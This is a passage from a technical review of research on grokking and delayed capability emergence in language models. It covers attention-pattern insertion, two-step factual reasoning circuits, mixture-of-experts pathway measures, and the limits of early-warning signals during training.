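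Barez and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar benchmark improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, which is evidence that they contribute to it.

### Attention patterns as the missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public checkpoints of Pythia models trained from ten different random seeds, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They tested abilities such as repeating a sequence, completing a pattern, and working out which person in a sentence receives an object. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The jump came at different training steps for different seeds, and some small models never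 acquired the ability being tested. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the jump. The earlier model could therefore already use the information but just wasn't attending to the right positions.

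This is good causal evidence about the components, and it doesn't require a complete account of the algorithm. But the method uses the later checkpoint, so it can explain a jump only after the jump has happened. It also picks the 16 heads that help most on the example being tested, which makes a large effect more likely.

In a smaller experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 separate parities, each of three bits. The loss fell in a series of jumps. During one jump that they examined closely, two heads began attending to the three bits relevant to one output. Adding the correct attention pattern to every head from the start made the network learn almost at once and without plateaus. Supplying the right structure in advance had also removed the delay in the earlier experiment on permutations.

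### Facts that take two steps

The closest match to grokking in a language-like task is two-step factual reasoning. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The model has to identify Michelle, the bridge entity, without writing the name down.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 artificial entities, and on a portion of the two-step facts that follow from 95 percent of those single facts. Training accuracy was over 99 percent after about 14,000 training steps, but accuracy on unseen two-step facts from the same 95 percent was at most 9.2 percent. It became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on two-step questions about the other 5 percent of single facts stayed at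 zero even after 2 million steps.

Researchers located the generalizing circuit with two methods. The logit lens converts a network's internal state at a given layer into scores for output tokens, showing which token the state most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the state from a different question and records how often the answer changes. After training, the network looks up the first fact in its lower layers, holds the bridge entity (the entity that links the two facts) in layer 5, and looks up the second fact in the layers above.

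The bridge entity was already present in layer 5 when grokking began. That state's effect on the answer was very weak at first and then grew. Wang and colleagues infer that the network first memorized each two-step answer directly and then gradually built the second lookup. The growing causal effect is effectively a progress measure, and they verify it by changing the internal states. They use it to explain grokking, not to determine when it happens.

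The circuit also explains the failures. The upper layers, where the second lookup happens, store only facts that appeared as the second step of some training example, so the lookup cannot find a fact that appeared only by itself. On a task that compares the attributes of two entities, the network did generalize to such facts.

They explain the switch by circuit efficiency, but storage scales differently than in modular addition. Let $\phi$ be the number of two-step training facts per single fact. For every single fact, a memorizing circuit stores $1 + \phi$ facts, while the generalizing circuit stores at most two copies of that fact. In the run above, $\phi$ was 7.2, so the memorizing circuit stored at least four times as much. Adding more entities doesn't change this ratio, which is why the speed of grokking depended on $\phi$ and hardly at all on the size of the training set. Modular addition,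 by contrast, has a critical dataset size.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, questioned how much of this process is specific to grokking. They used a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, so a fact learned for the first step is also available for the second. This network did eventually answer two-step questions about facts that it had seen only individually. Using the logit lens, they tracked the share of those questions for which the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers:

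| Stage | Training step |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy levels off | about 100,000 |
| The bridge entity appears consistently | about 300,000 |
| Answers become reliably correct | about 1,000,000 |

The bridge signal therefore came hundreds of thousands of steps before reliable answers.

When He, Zhang and colleagues added training questions that used the individually seen facts in both positions, the network learned the task in only about 300,000 steps, without a long delay. It answered through the same bridge entity. On familiar kinds of question, the grokked and non-grokked networks followed identical paths. They conclude that the reasoning path forms early in training and that grokking mostly connects more facts to it.

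A third network shows that inferring a circuit from an accuracy curve can be misleading. When the researchers added questions that used these facts only in the second position, its accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers, which they call "fake grokking". This network also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training. Even the network with the expected circuit handled a new fact only as the first step, not the second.

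These results depend on the logit lens, which shows what a state resembles but not whether the network uses that information. The lens could also miss a bridge entity that the network stores in another form. The tests covered only networks with shared weights, and the search for conditions that produce fake grokking was not exhaustive.

### Pathways through a 7-billion-parameter model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the largest attempt to study grokking without relying on a known algorithm. Li, Fan and Zhou studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given input. The sequence of experts that an input uses is its pathway.

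Their first measure, pathway distance, compares two inputs:

1. In each layer, rank the experts by their average routing weight for the input.
2. Keep the top experts until their weights add up to 0.7.
3. Write the chosen experts, layer by layer, as one sequence.
4. Count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one input's sequence into the other's.

If one input uses experts 3 and 1 and then expert 9, and another uses 3 and 5 and then 9, the distance is 1. A low average distance means that different inputs share much of their computation.

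The second measure, pathway consistency, follows one input from layer to layer. Each expert $k$ in layer $\ell$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}_\ell^k$ in the router's weights. Averaging these vectors by routing weight gives a single vector $\mathbf{e}_\ell$ for the layer. With $L$ layers, the measure is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(\mathbf{e}_\ell, \mathbf{e}_{\ell+1})}{\max_\ell \cos(\mathbf{e}_\ell, \mathbf{e}_{\ell+1}) + 10^{-8}},$$

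where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the cosines between successive layers are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, then $C$ is 0.17, and if they are all equal, it is 0. So a low value means smooth routing. Li and colleagues nevertheless report a positive correlation between consistency and accuracy and interpret it as a benefit of smooth routing, so their results probably use the opposite sign from the formula.

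Pathway distance was low early in training, rose as the model began to fit individual texts, and fell after its loss on them leveled off. Distances between mathematics and code texts did not fall steadily, which suggests that pathway sharing develops within a subject. Across the four subjects, accuracy correlated with distance at −0.93 to −0.98 and with consistency at 0.92 to 0.99. Its correlation with training loss was much weaker.

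The correlations come from very few points. Li and colleagues include only checkpoints after accuracy in a subject had begun its sustained rise. The rank correlations for mathematics, such as 0.9487 and 0.3162, are values that four checkpoints with one tie can produce. Four such points would reach the highest possible correlation by chance one time in 12. Because they leave out earlier checkpoints, the correlations also cannot be used to tell whether either measure changes before accuracy does.

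Calling the result grokking is also a stretch. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when its loss stays below a threshold and close to its final value. In one subject they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to an average probability of only about 14 to 22 percent for each correct token. OLMoE also trained on most of its text about once, so a low loss on a text may come from general skill at predicting text. They acknowledge that memorization in this sense differs from memorization through repetition.

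The delayed jumps they plot depend on how they sorted the examples. They group training texts by when their loss settles and benchmark questions by when the answers become consistently correct, then pair groups with similar content. Each curve must therefore change near the step that defines its group, so only the pairing can provide evidence of a delay between the loss settling and the answers becoming correct.

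The theory behind the measures also has a gap. Li and colleagues prove that simpler routing improves a bound on a one-layer model's error, assuming the router stays fixed, but in OLMoE the router's weights changed fastest. No experiment altered OLMoE's routing to test whether accuracy would change.

### Stable circuits

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes measuring how stable a model's circuits are across the subtasks of a task, and tests this on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. It hypothesizes that grokking occurs when the circuits become more stable and forgetting occurs when they become less stable. The study finds supporting evidence in factual retrieval, logical and commonsense reasoning, and tests of bias. An analyst could compute this measure on training data without knowing the algorithm the model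 learns. But because the hypothesis places the change in stability at the moment of grokking, the measure would indicate grokking as it happens rather than predict it.

Stability is also hard to interpret, because models can reorganize without losing an ability. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a model can keep the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), more than 60 percent of the connections in a small GPT-2 model's circuits for stored facts changed when it learned new facts. Replaying some of the old training examples reactivated parts of the old circuits and reduced forgetting.

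*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) measured how densely connected the circuits for individual concepts were. Density rose sharply in the first 1.5 passes through the new data and leveled off after about the fifth. When the models later forgot the concepts, density first rose again and then fell, so you can't tell from a rise in density alone whether a model is gaining or losing knowledge.

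### Many small jumps

The loss has a single jump in modular addition because the network learns one thing, but a language model learns many things at different times, and their jumps can average out to a smooth loss curve. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, and its average loss had several bumps, which matched when it learned individual digits of the answer. One digit's jump was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another's.

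The studies of language models and language-like tasks therefore differ in what they are trying to explain:

| Study | Test by intervention | Signal before the ability? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | ablation, small models only | no | one jump early in training |
| Howe | none on the previous-token head | yes, by about 15 percent of the run | one jump per run |
| Baherwani and colleagues | inserted attention patterns | no | one jump per ability and seed |
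| Wang and colleagues | replaced internal states | not measured | one delayed rise |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | none | yes, by hundreds of thousands of steps | one delayed rise |
| Li and colleagues | none in the large model | not tested | many, in different groups of data |

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found a fairly consistent order across several model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models trained on different data. Tasks represented by similar internal vectors also tended to have similar learning curves, so a task's curve could be forecast without testing the model on it.

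The output can also jump late because the output layer lags behind the internal representation. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), language models can learn an internal representation at one point in pretraining and learn to express it at another. A version of restricted loss for language models would therefore miss a feature that the network has formed but its output layer does not yet use.

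Barez and colleagues judge that no study has shown that quantitative results from grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining, which uses more data, fewer repetitions and different weight decay. They add that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they involve two-layer models and an ability whose precursor was already known. Most abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no failed runs for measuring false alarms. Barez and colleagues outline a system that would monitor an internal warning measure during training, intervene when it leaves an agreed range and then check the result, but nobody has published one that works at scale.
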